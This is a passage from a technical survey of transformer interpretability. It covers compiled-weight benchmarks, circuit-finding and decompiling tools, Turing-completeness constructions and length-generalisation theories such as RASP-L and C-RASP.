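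Even so, the answer key is only reliable for the kind of intervention used in training. The strictness loss makes spare components irrelevant when they take values from other inputs, but they can still add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues found that setting one spare component to zero in a bracket-counting model changed every answer. When they replaced all the spare components at once with their average values, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They point out that such drastic interventions also disrupt ordinary networks, but concede that the results of setting components to zero may mean the circuits are "not entirely true".

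### Do the rankings carry over?

On plain compiled models, the ranking of the tools depended on the replacement values, as the first table shows. Gupta and colleagues obtained a clearer ranking on their 16 main models. ACDC did best, but was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate, all at once, the effect of overwriting each edge, and integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging over intermediate steps. A version of subnetwork probing that masks edges came close behind, followed by the original version, which masks components. Plain attribution patching came last. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen score from plain attribution patching about 91% of the time.

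The way the models were made may partly explain this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Small gradients put tools that rely on them at a disadvantage.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct check on whether scores transfer. Following InterpBench, the researchers trained a network with a known circuit for the name task, then ran the same tools on it and on pretrained language models. The pretrained models have no answer key, so for these the researchers kept only the proposed circuit, at several sizes, and measured how far its behaviour was from the full model's, where a distance of 0 is best.

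| Tool | Known circuit: edge score (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
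| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The method that scored highest on the known circuit, a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, also did very well on both pretrained models. The rest of the ranking was a poor guide to performance on those models. Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit but best on GPT-2. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors at the two ends of an edge without overwriting anything, scored 0.71 on the known circuit but was hardly better than random on Qwen.

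Some of the disagreement may have other causes. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. The scores also measure different things, because a set of edges can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the edges the model normally uses. Still, Gupta and colleagues called their benchmark a worst case, meaning that tools that fail on it will not give faithful results on large models. The result for exact patching on GPT-2 suggests that this claim is too strong, at least if reproducing behaviour counts as success.

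### Explaining and comparing mechanisms

Finding the right edges doesn't explain what the components do. Khan and colleagues used 84 of the InterpBench models to test whether language models could explain this. Their system gives a language model the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. The language model then inspects each component, proposes a role for it and writes code to test the proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at assigning each component to one of five types, where it scored 79%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing the whole task, where it scored 83%.

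They then tried three of the language models on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model. Three human raters compared the explanations with the roles the researchers had worked out through their own interventions. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained 6. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, got only 1 right. It often treated a component as important because the component's output correlated with the answer, even though overwriting that component made little difference. The reversal from the benchmark is large, although the test covered only 10 components in one circuit.

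An answer key also can't show how a tool arrived at a correct answer. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their system with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on the same language model. Each system described the task correctly about 77% of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 cases it guessed the task from the examples without ever loading the network.

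Researchers can also use known mechanisms to calibrate a test of whether two networks share an algorithm, even if nobody can state what it is. Sun and Toneva used the permutation-checking programs described in the previous section for this purpose, making the 100 variants of each program with the InterpBench method. Their test takes two variants of network A and one of network B, and checks whether the first A variant's internal vectors resemble the second A variant's more than the B variant's. The score is 1 if this happens about half the time, as it should when A and B share an algorithm, and 0 if it always happens.

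Sun and Toneva then applied the test to trained language models on the name task. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. The agreement is encouraging, but models in a family also share training data and much of their design, which could make their vectors similar for reasons other than a shared circuit. Two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

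### Translating weights back into programs

A compiler can produce unlimited pairs of programs and weights, so researchers can also train a network to translate weights back into programs. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated and compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler is a transformer based on the design of the speech recogniser Whisper. It takes each weight matrix as one token, labelled with the matrix's type and place in the network, and generates a program piece by piece.

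On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's outputs compiled, 73% computed the same function as the original and 26% matched it exactly. The last two figures differ partly because some outputs differed from the original only in trivial ways. In one case the decompiler wrote "x if x is positive, otherwise 0" where the original took the absolute value of x, but x was a count, so it could never be negative. But 73% overstates how often the decompiler recovered the mechanism, since two programs can compute the same function in different ways. In a sample of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program in the data, although only about 5% had identical code.

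*Inverse Tracr* proposes a similar decompiler and outlines steps for extending it to arbitrary transformers. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) also generated RASP code from compiled models.

Thurnherr and Riesen did not test their decompiler on normally trained networks, so its 73% says nothing about how well it would do there. They expect difficulties, because Tracr's weights are sparse and orderly while trained weights are dense. Since hidden units can come in any order, a decompiler would also have to recognise the same program in a huge number of arrangements. Size is a further obstacle, as the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it translates. (A later section covers programs recovered from ordinarily trained models.)

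Thurnherr and Riesen suggest compressed Tracr models as a stepping stone, because gradient descent sets some of their weights. But the answer key is less certain for these models too, because compression can change how a model stores a variable, as it apparently did in the sorting model.

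## Turing machines and whole computers built into weights

The constructions so far each carry out one algorithm in a fixed number of layers. But a language model runs all its layers again for every token it writes, and each new token joins the input for the next run. This repetition provides the loop that RASP lacks, and it lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

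A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a transition table, which gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move the head. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can. A system that can simulate every Turing machine is Turing-complete. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) announced that transformers are Turing-complete, and *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gave the full proof.

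### One token for each step

Each token the transformer outputs records one step of the Turing machine: the new state, the symbol written and the head's move (+1 for right, −1 for left). The transformer has no tape, so before each new token it has to reconstruct from these records where the head is and which symbol is there.

Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, simplify the proof and follow a small machine that checks whether the length of a string of 1s is a power of two. The machine repeatedly crosses out every second 1 until only one is left. On the input 1 1 it starts in state A with its head on cell 0, and its first steps use these rules (with letters for the states):

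- State A, reading 1: erase it, move right and go to state B.
- State B, reading 1: replace it with x, move right and go to state C.
- State C, reading a blank: leave it, move left and go to state D.
- State D, reading x: leave it, move left and stay in state D.

The input takes up positions 0 and 1 of the token sequence, and a start marker takes position 2. The token at position 3 records a dummy step that puts the machine in state A without moving the head. From there the transformer continues as follows:

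| Position | Newest token | Head on cell | Symbol there | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (A, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (B, blank, +1) |
| 4 | (B, blank, +1) | 1 | 1 | (C, x, +1) |
| 5 | (C, x, +1) | 2 | blank | (D, blank, −1) |
| 6 | (D, blank, −1) | 1 | x | (D, x, −1) |

In the last row the head has returned to cell 1, where the machine replaced the 1 with an x. The transformer gets from the newest token to the next one in four stages:

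1. A feed-forward layer splits the newest token into the state D, the written blank and the move −1.
2. Uniform attention averages all the moves so far. Over positions 0 to 6 they are 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, +1 and −1, so the average is 1/7. Another attention head converts this into a cell number by giving each position j the score (2j − j²)/7. This is a flattened version of the parabola used for lookups, and it peaks at j = 1.
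3. A further attention head looks for the latest token that wrote to cell 1. If the token at position j wrote to cell c, its score is 2c − c² + j/14. The token at position 5 wrote to cell 1 and scores about 1.36, while those at positions 4 and 6 wrote to cells 0 and 2 and score about 0.29 and 0.43. The head therefore fetches the x. If several tokens had written to cell 1, the term j/14 would favour the latest. It always stays below 1/2, so it can't make the wrong cell win.
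4. A feed-forward layer applies the transition table. Given D and x, it produces (D, x, −1), with one hidden unit for each pair of values as in Tracr.

At position 4 the head reaches cell 1 for the first time. No token has written there yet, so the highest score falls on a token that wrote to another cell. A feed-forward layer detects the mismatch and uses the input symbol for cell 1 instead, or a blank if the input ends before that cell.

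Pérez and colleagues use one layer to read the input and three more to apply the transition table, locate the head and fetch the symbol. For a machine with seven states and three symbols, every vector has 37 entries, however long the machine runs. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements a related construction. The library takes a transition table, such as one for checking that brackets balance, and produces the weights without training.

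### What the proof assumes

In this proof, the network computes with exact fractions of unlimited length. After a million tokens, moving the head by one cell changes the average move by only one millionth, so the network can't determine the head's position if its number format can't represent such a small difference. The required precision grows slowly, at about log₂ T bits for T steps, or roughly 30 bits for a billion steps. But Pérez and colleagues show that no fixed number of bits is enough in their setting. With fixed precision, the positional encoding can take only finitely many values, so it has the same effect as a larger alphabet. A transformer without true positions can't distinguish inputs that contain the same symbols in the same proportions, such as aabb and aaabbb.

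The proof also relies on hard attention. In the second stage above, the right cell number's score is 1/7 higher than the next-highest score. After a million tokens, the gap is one millionth. Hard attention still picks the highest score, but softmax would need query and key weights that grow with the length of the text. The transformer also has to write at least one token for every step of the machine. As Chiang and colleagues point out, it can't simulate a Turing machine if it has to answer immediately.

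Later proofs weakened these assumptions, usually by using a larger network or more tokens. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2021) reduced the precision required. As Bates explains, its construction stores step numbers and head positions in binary, so each entry of the vector needs to hold only one bit. The transformer finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, with one attention layer for each bit of the step number. Runs of up to 100 steps take seven layers, and longer runs need a deeper and wider network.

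Li and Wang kept both the weights and the number of bits fixed. Zhou and Lu (2026), who extend this work in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, describe the transformer as treating its recent tokens as queues. It reads the symbol at the front of a queue by looking back a fixed distance, and adds a symbol at the rear by writing a token. This is slow, because the transformer may have to cycle through the whole stored tape to simulate one step. That fixed distance also depends on how much tape the machine needs. In Zhou and Lu's version, longer problems would require changing the positional encoding and the context window, but not the trained parameters.

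Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, study transformers closer to those in use. In their construction, every entry of the residual stream is −1, 0 or 1. The highest attention score then exceeds the next highest by a margin that barely shrinks as the text gets longer, and moderately larger query and key weights make softmax behave almost like hard attention. Extra feed-forward layers round away the remaining errors. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. However, the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

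A proof by Jiang and colleagues (2026) uses softmax with completely fixed weights but needs an exponential number of tokens. The table compares the resources required for a machine that runs for t steps.

| Proof | Attention | Bits per number | Size of network | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Grows with log t | Fixed | About t |
| Wei and colleagues | Hard | Fixed | Grows with log t | About t |
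| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Grows with t | Fixed | Exponential in t |
| Zhou and Lu, without extra loops | Hard or softmax | Fixed | Fixed | More than t, depending on the tape used |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Grows with log log t | Grows with log t | About t |

### Computers that run in a loop

A transformer can also repeat its layers without writing any tokens. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) compare the input of such a looped transformer to a punch card, in which some columns hold instructions and others hold memory. Each pass through the layers processes all the columns, carries out one instruction and overwrites the memory where necessary.

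Their computer can run on a single instruction called SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". Each SUBLEQ instruction names two memory cells, a and b, and another instruction, c. The computer subtracts the number in a from the number in b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, it jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it continues with the next instruction. Every other operation can be built from this one. To add 3 to 5, for example, a program uses a spare cell containing 0. It subtracts the 3 from the spare cell, which leaves −3, and then subtracts that −3 from the 5, which gives 8. It then subtracts the spare cell from itself to reset it to 0.

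According to *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026), one of this construction's ten layers fetches the instruction, two read the numbers, three subtract, one writes the result and three decide which instruction comes next. Turkcan's own looped computer offers 22 instructions in eight layers, mainly by preparing each instruction's inputs so that one shared subtraction gives the right answer. It has 4.7 million parameters in its default size and runs programs compiled from a subset of C, including a 284-instruction Sudoku solver.

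In Loom, attention fetches an instruction by comparing addresses. Each address is a list of bits written as +1 or −1, and one column stores the address of the current instruction. If that address is (+1, −1, +1), its dot product is 3 with the matching address and at most 1 with any other three-bit address. The match therefore scores at least 2 higher than any other address, however many columns there are, and Turkcan multiplies the scores by ten so that softmax picks it out.

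A looped computer of this kind has a fixed-size memory, so it is finite and does the same amount of work for every instruction. Doubling the number of columns makes Loom's addresses one bit longer, which requires a slightly wider network with newly built weights.

### Percepta's interpreter

In March 2026 the AI company Percepta combined token-by-token generation with a practical instruction set. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C compiles to. The network has seven layers, a width of 36 and 18 attention heads, so each head works with only two dimensions. The program is part of the input, and the transformer runs it by writing out a trace of its execution. To add 3 and 5, it writes the bytes of 3, then 5, then 8, each followed by a short token that records how the stack of stored numbers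 has changed. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

The mechanism closely resembles the Turing machine simulation. The trace can only grow, so the transformer reads the current value of a memory cell from the latest token that wrote to it. It tracks its place in the program by adding up all the changes so far, averaging them and multiplying by the number of tokens. Lookups use the same parabola as before, which needs only two entries in each key and query.

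Ordinary attention would compare each query with every earlier key, so a program would slow down as its trace grew. The two-dimensional heads avoid this. A key with two entries is a point on a plane, and a query is a direction. The key with the highest score is the point furthest in that direction, which is always on the outer boundary of the set. If software keeps the boundary points sorted, it can find that key in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. For a million tokens, that means roughly 20 comparisons instead of a million. The shortcut requires hard attention, although Tzamos suggests approximating softmax by retrieving a few of the highest-scoring keys. Percepta's system writes more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and runs programs for millions of steps.

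Percepta's own descriptions indicate that it compiled these weights rather than training them, although the project page for *Loom* leaves the question open. Percepta's post does say that "the model learns an interpreter whose behavior is encoded in its weights", but "learns" is a loose choice of word, since the next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". On its GitHub page, Percepta also describes the accompanying software as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights". The post describes no training data or training procedure. In it, Percepta also promises that the transformer will execute every correct program correctly, which a construction can justify but test results for a trained model can't.

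*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes an independent reconstruction, which shows that training was at least unnecessary. It reports setting the weights of a similar network analytically and getting the same tokens as a conventional interpreter.

Percepta's perfect score on hard Sudoku puzzles is therefore evidence about its compiler and the solver program, not about what transformers learn from data. Tzamos separately claims that networks with two-dimensional heads are flexible enough to train efficiently, but how capable large models of this kind would become is still unknown.

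### Do more realistic proofs predict training better?

Pérez and colleagues, who gave the original proof, write that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice, and they mention evidence that transformers struggle with inputs of unfamiliar lengths. Since then, researchers have tried to bring such proofs closer to learning in two ways.

Wei and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for proofs that a family of networks can approximate a function. They objected to constructions that depend on unrealistic devices, such as storing all of a function's values in the digits of an infinitely precise number. A family of networks that can do this can fit any data, so a good fit is no evidence of accuracy on new inputs. Under their standard, an approximation is "statistically meaningful" only if it can also be learned from a limited number of examples. Roughly,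 a network that fits the examples best within its family, by a suitable measure, must also be accurate on new inputs from the same source.

They proved that transformers can approximate Turing machines in this sense. The number of examples needed is at most polynomial in the number of symbols, the number of states and the logarithm of the running time. Running time therefore has little effect, because going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles its logarithm. This is a much stronger result than proving that suitable weights exist. But it assumes that the best-fitting network has been found, which gradient descent may fail to do. It also covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the examples, so it does not guarantee length generalisation.

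Brösamle and Eckstein instead tested whether a proof with more realistic assumptions better predicts the behavior of trained models. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard program for solving Sudoku, which tries a digit, follows the consequences and backtracks when it gets stuck. One group of models wrote the whole search as a single scratchpad. Another group wrote it in segments of 512 tokens, each followed by a summary of the solver's state, and continued from each summary alone. They trained all the models on 20 billion tokens.

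With segments, a six-layer model learned the procedure well, and more layers helped little. A model of the same size that wrote a single scratchpad did poorly on long searches. When its training puzzles needed up to 16,384 tokens, its accuracy fell well before that length. The proofs suggest different remedies. In the older ones, a fixed network needs more precise numbers as the text gets longer, while in Brösamle and Eckstein's newer one, the precision can stay low but the network has to grow.

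The experiment favoured the newer proof, since two extra layers fixed the problem, whereas switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Higher precision could have helped, because bfloat16 can't represent every whole number up to 16,384 and the 32-bit format can. Still, deeper networks often learn better for reasons unrelated to Turing machines, and this was one task with one kind of training data. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show that the deeper model worked like the construction. Brösamle and Eckstein also acknowledge that their theory is too optimistic about finite automata, which are simple machines without a tape. They prove that transformers can simulate these machines, but in practice transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

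In their proof for models that use summaries, the size of the network depends on how much tape the machine uses, not on how long it runs. Every Sudoku needs about the same amount of memory, so a model trained on short searches might be able to carry out very long ones. With summaries, a 12-layer model trained on searches of at most 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest ones, which required between one and nine million tokens each. This result is a counterexample to Tzamos's claim, made two months earlier, that learned approaches "completely stumble" on hard Sudokus.

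The training data helped a great deal because it spelled out every step of the program. By contrast, Zhou and Lu's looped transformer can carry out many steps of a machine before it writes one token, so most of the computation never appears in the text. They conjecture that this would be hard to learn through next-token prediction, because the training signal applies only to the tokens and not to the hidden steps between them. They did no experiments to test this.

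### What universality leaves open

Even with realistic assumptions, a proof of Turing completeness would not identify the program that training finds, because it shows only that suitable weights exist for every program, including programs that give wrong answers.

Suppose a transformer learns to recognise powers of two from strings of up to fifteen 1s. The machine traced above gives the right answer on all of them. So does a program that accepts only lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8, but it wrongly rejects a string of sixteen 1s. A third program also gives the right answer on the training strings and accepts length 16, but rejects length 32. A universal transformer can implement any of the three with suitable weights, and all three fit the training data equally well. Turing completeness is therefore compatible with either answer the trained model might give on sixteen 1s.

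To predict the outcome, a theory needs some account of how training selects among these programs. It could assume a preference for short programs, which researchers can build into training with description-length objectives based on Turing machines. Researchers can also narrow the choice through the data, using written-out Sudoku searches or, for arithmetic, scratchpads modelled on a Turing machine's tape. The constructions could also serve as starting points for training. Bates offers the library partly for experiments on whether hand-set weights remain stable under further gradient descent.

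Proofs of impossibility are more informative about training, because no choice of data or optimiser can produce weights that don't exist. Zhou and Lu cite one for transformers that write a scratchpad and can look back over all of it. If the scratchpad's length is at most polynomial in the input's length, and each token takes polynomial time to compute, such a transformer can solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

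## Copying, sorting and counting: programs recovered from trained models

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, the 2023 paper that introduced RASP-L, predicts which programs training will find for simple symbolic tasks. It conjectures that a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those in training if one short program that is easy for transformers solves the task at every length.

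### The RASP-L conjecture

The conjecture sets three conditions:

- A single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is simple, which means that someone can write it in RASP-L.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits it and then fails on other inputs.

These conditions rest on the idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. A counting task shows why varied data matters. The model receives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and must write 2 3 4 5 followed by an end marker. Models trained on sequences of many lengths up to 60 counted almost perfectly up to length 150. Models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all. A program that stops after a fixed number of tokens would fit that data just as well.

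RASP-L mainly restricts what a program can do with positions. A program can check which of two positions comes first, or step to a neighbouring position, but it can't do any other arithmetic on them. This rules out the handwritten reversal program described earlier, which computes "length minus index minus 1". The restriction exists because position vectors learned for such arithmetic on 20 tokens would probably not work on 50. RASP-L also limits all numbers to small integers and lets each position use only itself and earlier positions, as in models that generate text. Unlike RASP, it lets attention return the largest or smallest selected value as well as the average.

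The researchers wrote short RASP-L programs for four tasks: counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated tokens. Transformers generalised to longer inputs on all four, though sometimes only to modestly longer ones. Transformers trained to copy strings of up to 40 tokens did so perfectly at 50. The researchers found no short program for parity, for addition in its usual format, or for copying strings made of only two symbols, and transformers failed to generalise on all three. On parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training.

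The conjecture is about behaviour. The researchers do not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program. Some theorists also doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), a large transformer with random starting weights chaotically mixes many computations, so training may not easily pick out the useful one.

### C-RASP and the theorem about an ideal learner

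Failing to write a RASP-L program does not prove that none exists, and the language is too loosely defined for such proofs. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed this with C-RASP, or Counting RASP, which Yang and Chiang had defined precisely. Its central operation is a count over a prefix, the part of the input up to the current position:

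C(i) = #[j ≤ i] P(j)

This is the number of positions j, from the start up to i, where the statement P is true. A program can add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine the resulting yes-or-no answers with "and" and "not". For the majority vote on 1 1 0 1 0, it needs two counts and a comparison:

| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0s so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
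| More 1s than 0s? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The output is the answer at the last position. A transformer can compare two counts using uniform attention, since comparing their averages over the same positions gives the same result.

Huang, Yang and colleagues added two ways to use position. A count can cover only nearby positions, such as the one just before i, and a statement can depend on a repeating pattern of positions, such as every third one. Programs in the extended language can copy strings without repeats, but not arbitrary strings.

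The proof for arbitrary strings cuts an input of 2N symbols in half. In any transformer that uses position only in these two ways, the second half can be computed from a summary of the first half whose length is proportional to log N. Going from a thousand symbols to a million doubles the summary's length but multiplies the information in a random string by a thousand, so the summary eventually becomes too short to reproduce the string.

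Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that, for each length n, has the correct output for every input of length up to n/2. From all transformers that reproduce those outputs exactly and can read inputs of length n, it chooses one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends only on position. If the task has a program in the extended C-RASP, then beyond some value of n every transformer chosen this way is correct on all inputs up to length n.

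The proof works by elimination. The correct program sets an upper bound on the complexity score, and only finitely many different algorithms fall within that bound. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the known examples reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

Unlike this learner, gradient descent uses only a sample of inputs and may never reach the lowest score. Ordinary training also does not include this score, although Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that standard random starting weights tend to keep the position term small. The theorem does not specify how large n must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes restricted versions of parity for which C-RASP programs exist. The theory therefore predicts success on them, but the paper suggests that transformers might generalise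 only after seeing an astronomically large sample.

Even so, C-RASP predicted the behaviour of normally trained models well. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The models generalised to the longer inputs only on the 13 languages with programs, and the algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. A later section covers tasks where C-RASP predicts wrongly. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle express every task in this comparison, so expressivity alone could not have predicted which tasks the models would fail. But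 the researchers had searched for model settings that worked well up to length 100, so the results show what training can achieve with suitable settings, not what it usually achieves.

### Turning trained weights into a program

A correct prediction about longer inputs does not reveal the mechanism. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism most directly so far by extracting programs from the weights of trained models. Unlike the decompiler for Tracr models described earlier, their method works on transformers trained in the usual way. They used small models with the GPT-2 architecture, which learns a separate vector for each position.

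The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a new dialect that keeps softmax attention. Each input vector is the sum of a token part and a position part, so the attention score between two vectors is a sum of four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with its own table of scores. The rows and columns of these tables stand for tokens or positions, so a person can read the tables, unlike the original matrices.

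For a network with one layer and one head, the full program has 13 lines. Each additional layer multiplies the number of paths from input to output, so the program for a model with four layers of four heads has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers proved that the full program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if layer normalisation is linear. It isn't linear in practice, because it divides each vector by a number that depends on that vector, so they replaced this number with a trained constant and measured how much the outputs changed.

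The next step is to prune the program by causal intervention. Each connection gets a gate that either lets the real value through or replaces it with a learned constant. An optimiser adjusts all the gates together to keep the outputs close to the original while using few connections, whereas ACDC, the circuit-finding tool described earlier, tests one connection at a time. Pruning starts with large groups of lines, so the software never has to write out all 16 million.

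Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and feed-forward operations with primitives, which are simple operations from a library. One primitive selects keys that equal the query, another selects the previous position, and another keeps only the largest entry of a vector. If no primitive fits a table, the software tries to reduce it to a few whole numbers, and a person interprets the result.

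Huang, Bakalova and colleagues counted a model as decompiled if a pruned program matched its predictions on at least 90% of inputs. An input matched only if the predictions agreed at every position where the model had been trained to answer. They trained the models on lengths of up to about 50, tested generalisation up to 150, and required the programs to match over the whole range, including any mistakes the models made.

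| Tasks | Models generalised? | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying with repeats, as the RASP-L conjecture predicts. This count uses the model that generalised best on each task. The recovered programs were often very short, but one, from a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, had 16,201,616 lines before pruning reduced it to three.

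Successful decompilation also coincided with generalisation within a single training run. After 1,400 steps, a model learning to copy was 99.9% accurate on training lengths but only 81% accurate on lengths of 101 to 150, and the researchers could not decompile it. By the end of training, it was 99.1% accurate on the longer inputs, and they could decompile it into a readable program.

### How the recovered programs work

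The copying program has two attention steps. The first gives each position the token just before it. The second searches for a position whose previous token equals the current token and copies the token found there. Suppose the input is 7 3 9, between a start marker and a separator. After the first step, the positions hold:

| Token | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | start | 7 | 3 | 9 |

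The model then writes the copy one token at a time:

| Newest token | Search for a position preceded by | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| separator | start | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | end marker |

The separator needs a special rule that directs the search to the token after the start marker. In the last row, no ordinary token follows the 9, so a constant that favours the end marker determines the output. The procedure does not depend on the length of the string.

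Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head and have also found it in large language models. The 2023 paper proposed it for copying before anyone extracted it from a model trained on this task. Repeats cause trouble because they can give the search more than one equally good match. In 7 3 7 9, for example, both the 3 and the 9 follow a 7.

If no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, a model can match the last two tokens instead of one. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues found a model doing this in two ways during a single training run. At step 3,300, the model scored the two matches separately and added the scores. By the end of training, it used a feed-forward layer to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable and matched on that variable. Accuracy on the longest inputs was above 99% at both points, so testing the model's answers would not have revealed the change.

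The sorting program uses one attention step and a feed-forward layer. Given 10 15 4 9, the model has to write 4 9 10 15. A separate pattern at the separator selects the smallest number as the first output. At each later step, attention gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the newest one. After 4, it gives the most weight to 9, less to 10 and least to 15. The feed-forward layer keeps only the number with the most weight, so the next output is 9. After 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads out, and the feed-forward layer turns this spread into an end marker.

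This differs from the handwritten RASP program, which counts how many numbers are smaller than each token, and from the bucket sort that Weiss and colleagues suspected in their trained models. The task was also different, because their models produced the whole sorted list at once, whereas these write one number at a time and have to find only the next one.

For counting, the model has learned a lookup table that maps each number in its vocabulary directly to the next, such as 12 to 13 and 13 to 14. Attention handles the start and the end of the sequence. The model cannot use the table to count past the largest number in its vocabulary.

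The majority program is close to the hand-built averaging construction, except that it needs no ramp, because the shares of 0s and 1s directly become the scores for answering 0 or 1. On the inputs tested, this program always agreed with the trained model. For majority, at least, training found nearly the same mechanism that a person would build by hand. (A later section describes the program recovered for nested brackets.)

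### How much the failures prove

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues see the failures as evidence that models which do not generalise contain no short program, but the decompilation method may have caused some of them. All five of the generalising language models that resisted decompilation depended on ordinary layer normalisation and changed their answers too much without it. On the task of recognising correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth, the method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not for 3, although the depth-3 model was 100% accurate up to length 150. It seems unlikely that only depth 3 has no simple program.

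Another of the five, a language called flip-flop, may be a correct negative result. The model has to remember the most recent important symbol and ignore any filler after it. Flip-flop has no C-RASP program, and the models in the earlier study failed on longer strings. The 2026 model scored 100%, but the researchers suggest their random test strings were not hard enough to expose its mistakes.

Requiring a program to match the model on long inputs also makes some models harder to decompile. Six models were almost perfect on training lengths and poor on longer ones. When the researchers required a match only on training lengths, they could decompile three of the six. They still could not decompile the other three, so those models' mechanisms seem to be complicated even where their answers are right. The three recovered programs do not explain the models' mistakes on longer inputs, because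 the programs stop matching the models there.

To see how much depends on chance, the researchers trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reverse, no repeated token | 8 | 9 | 4 |
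| Copy, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 |

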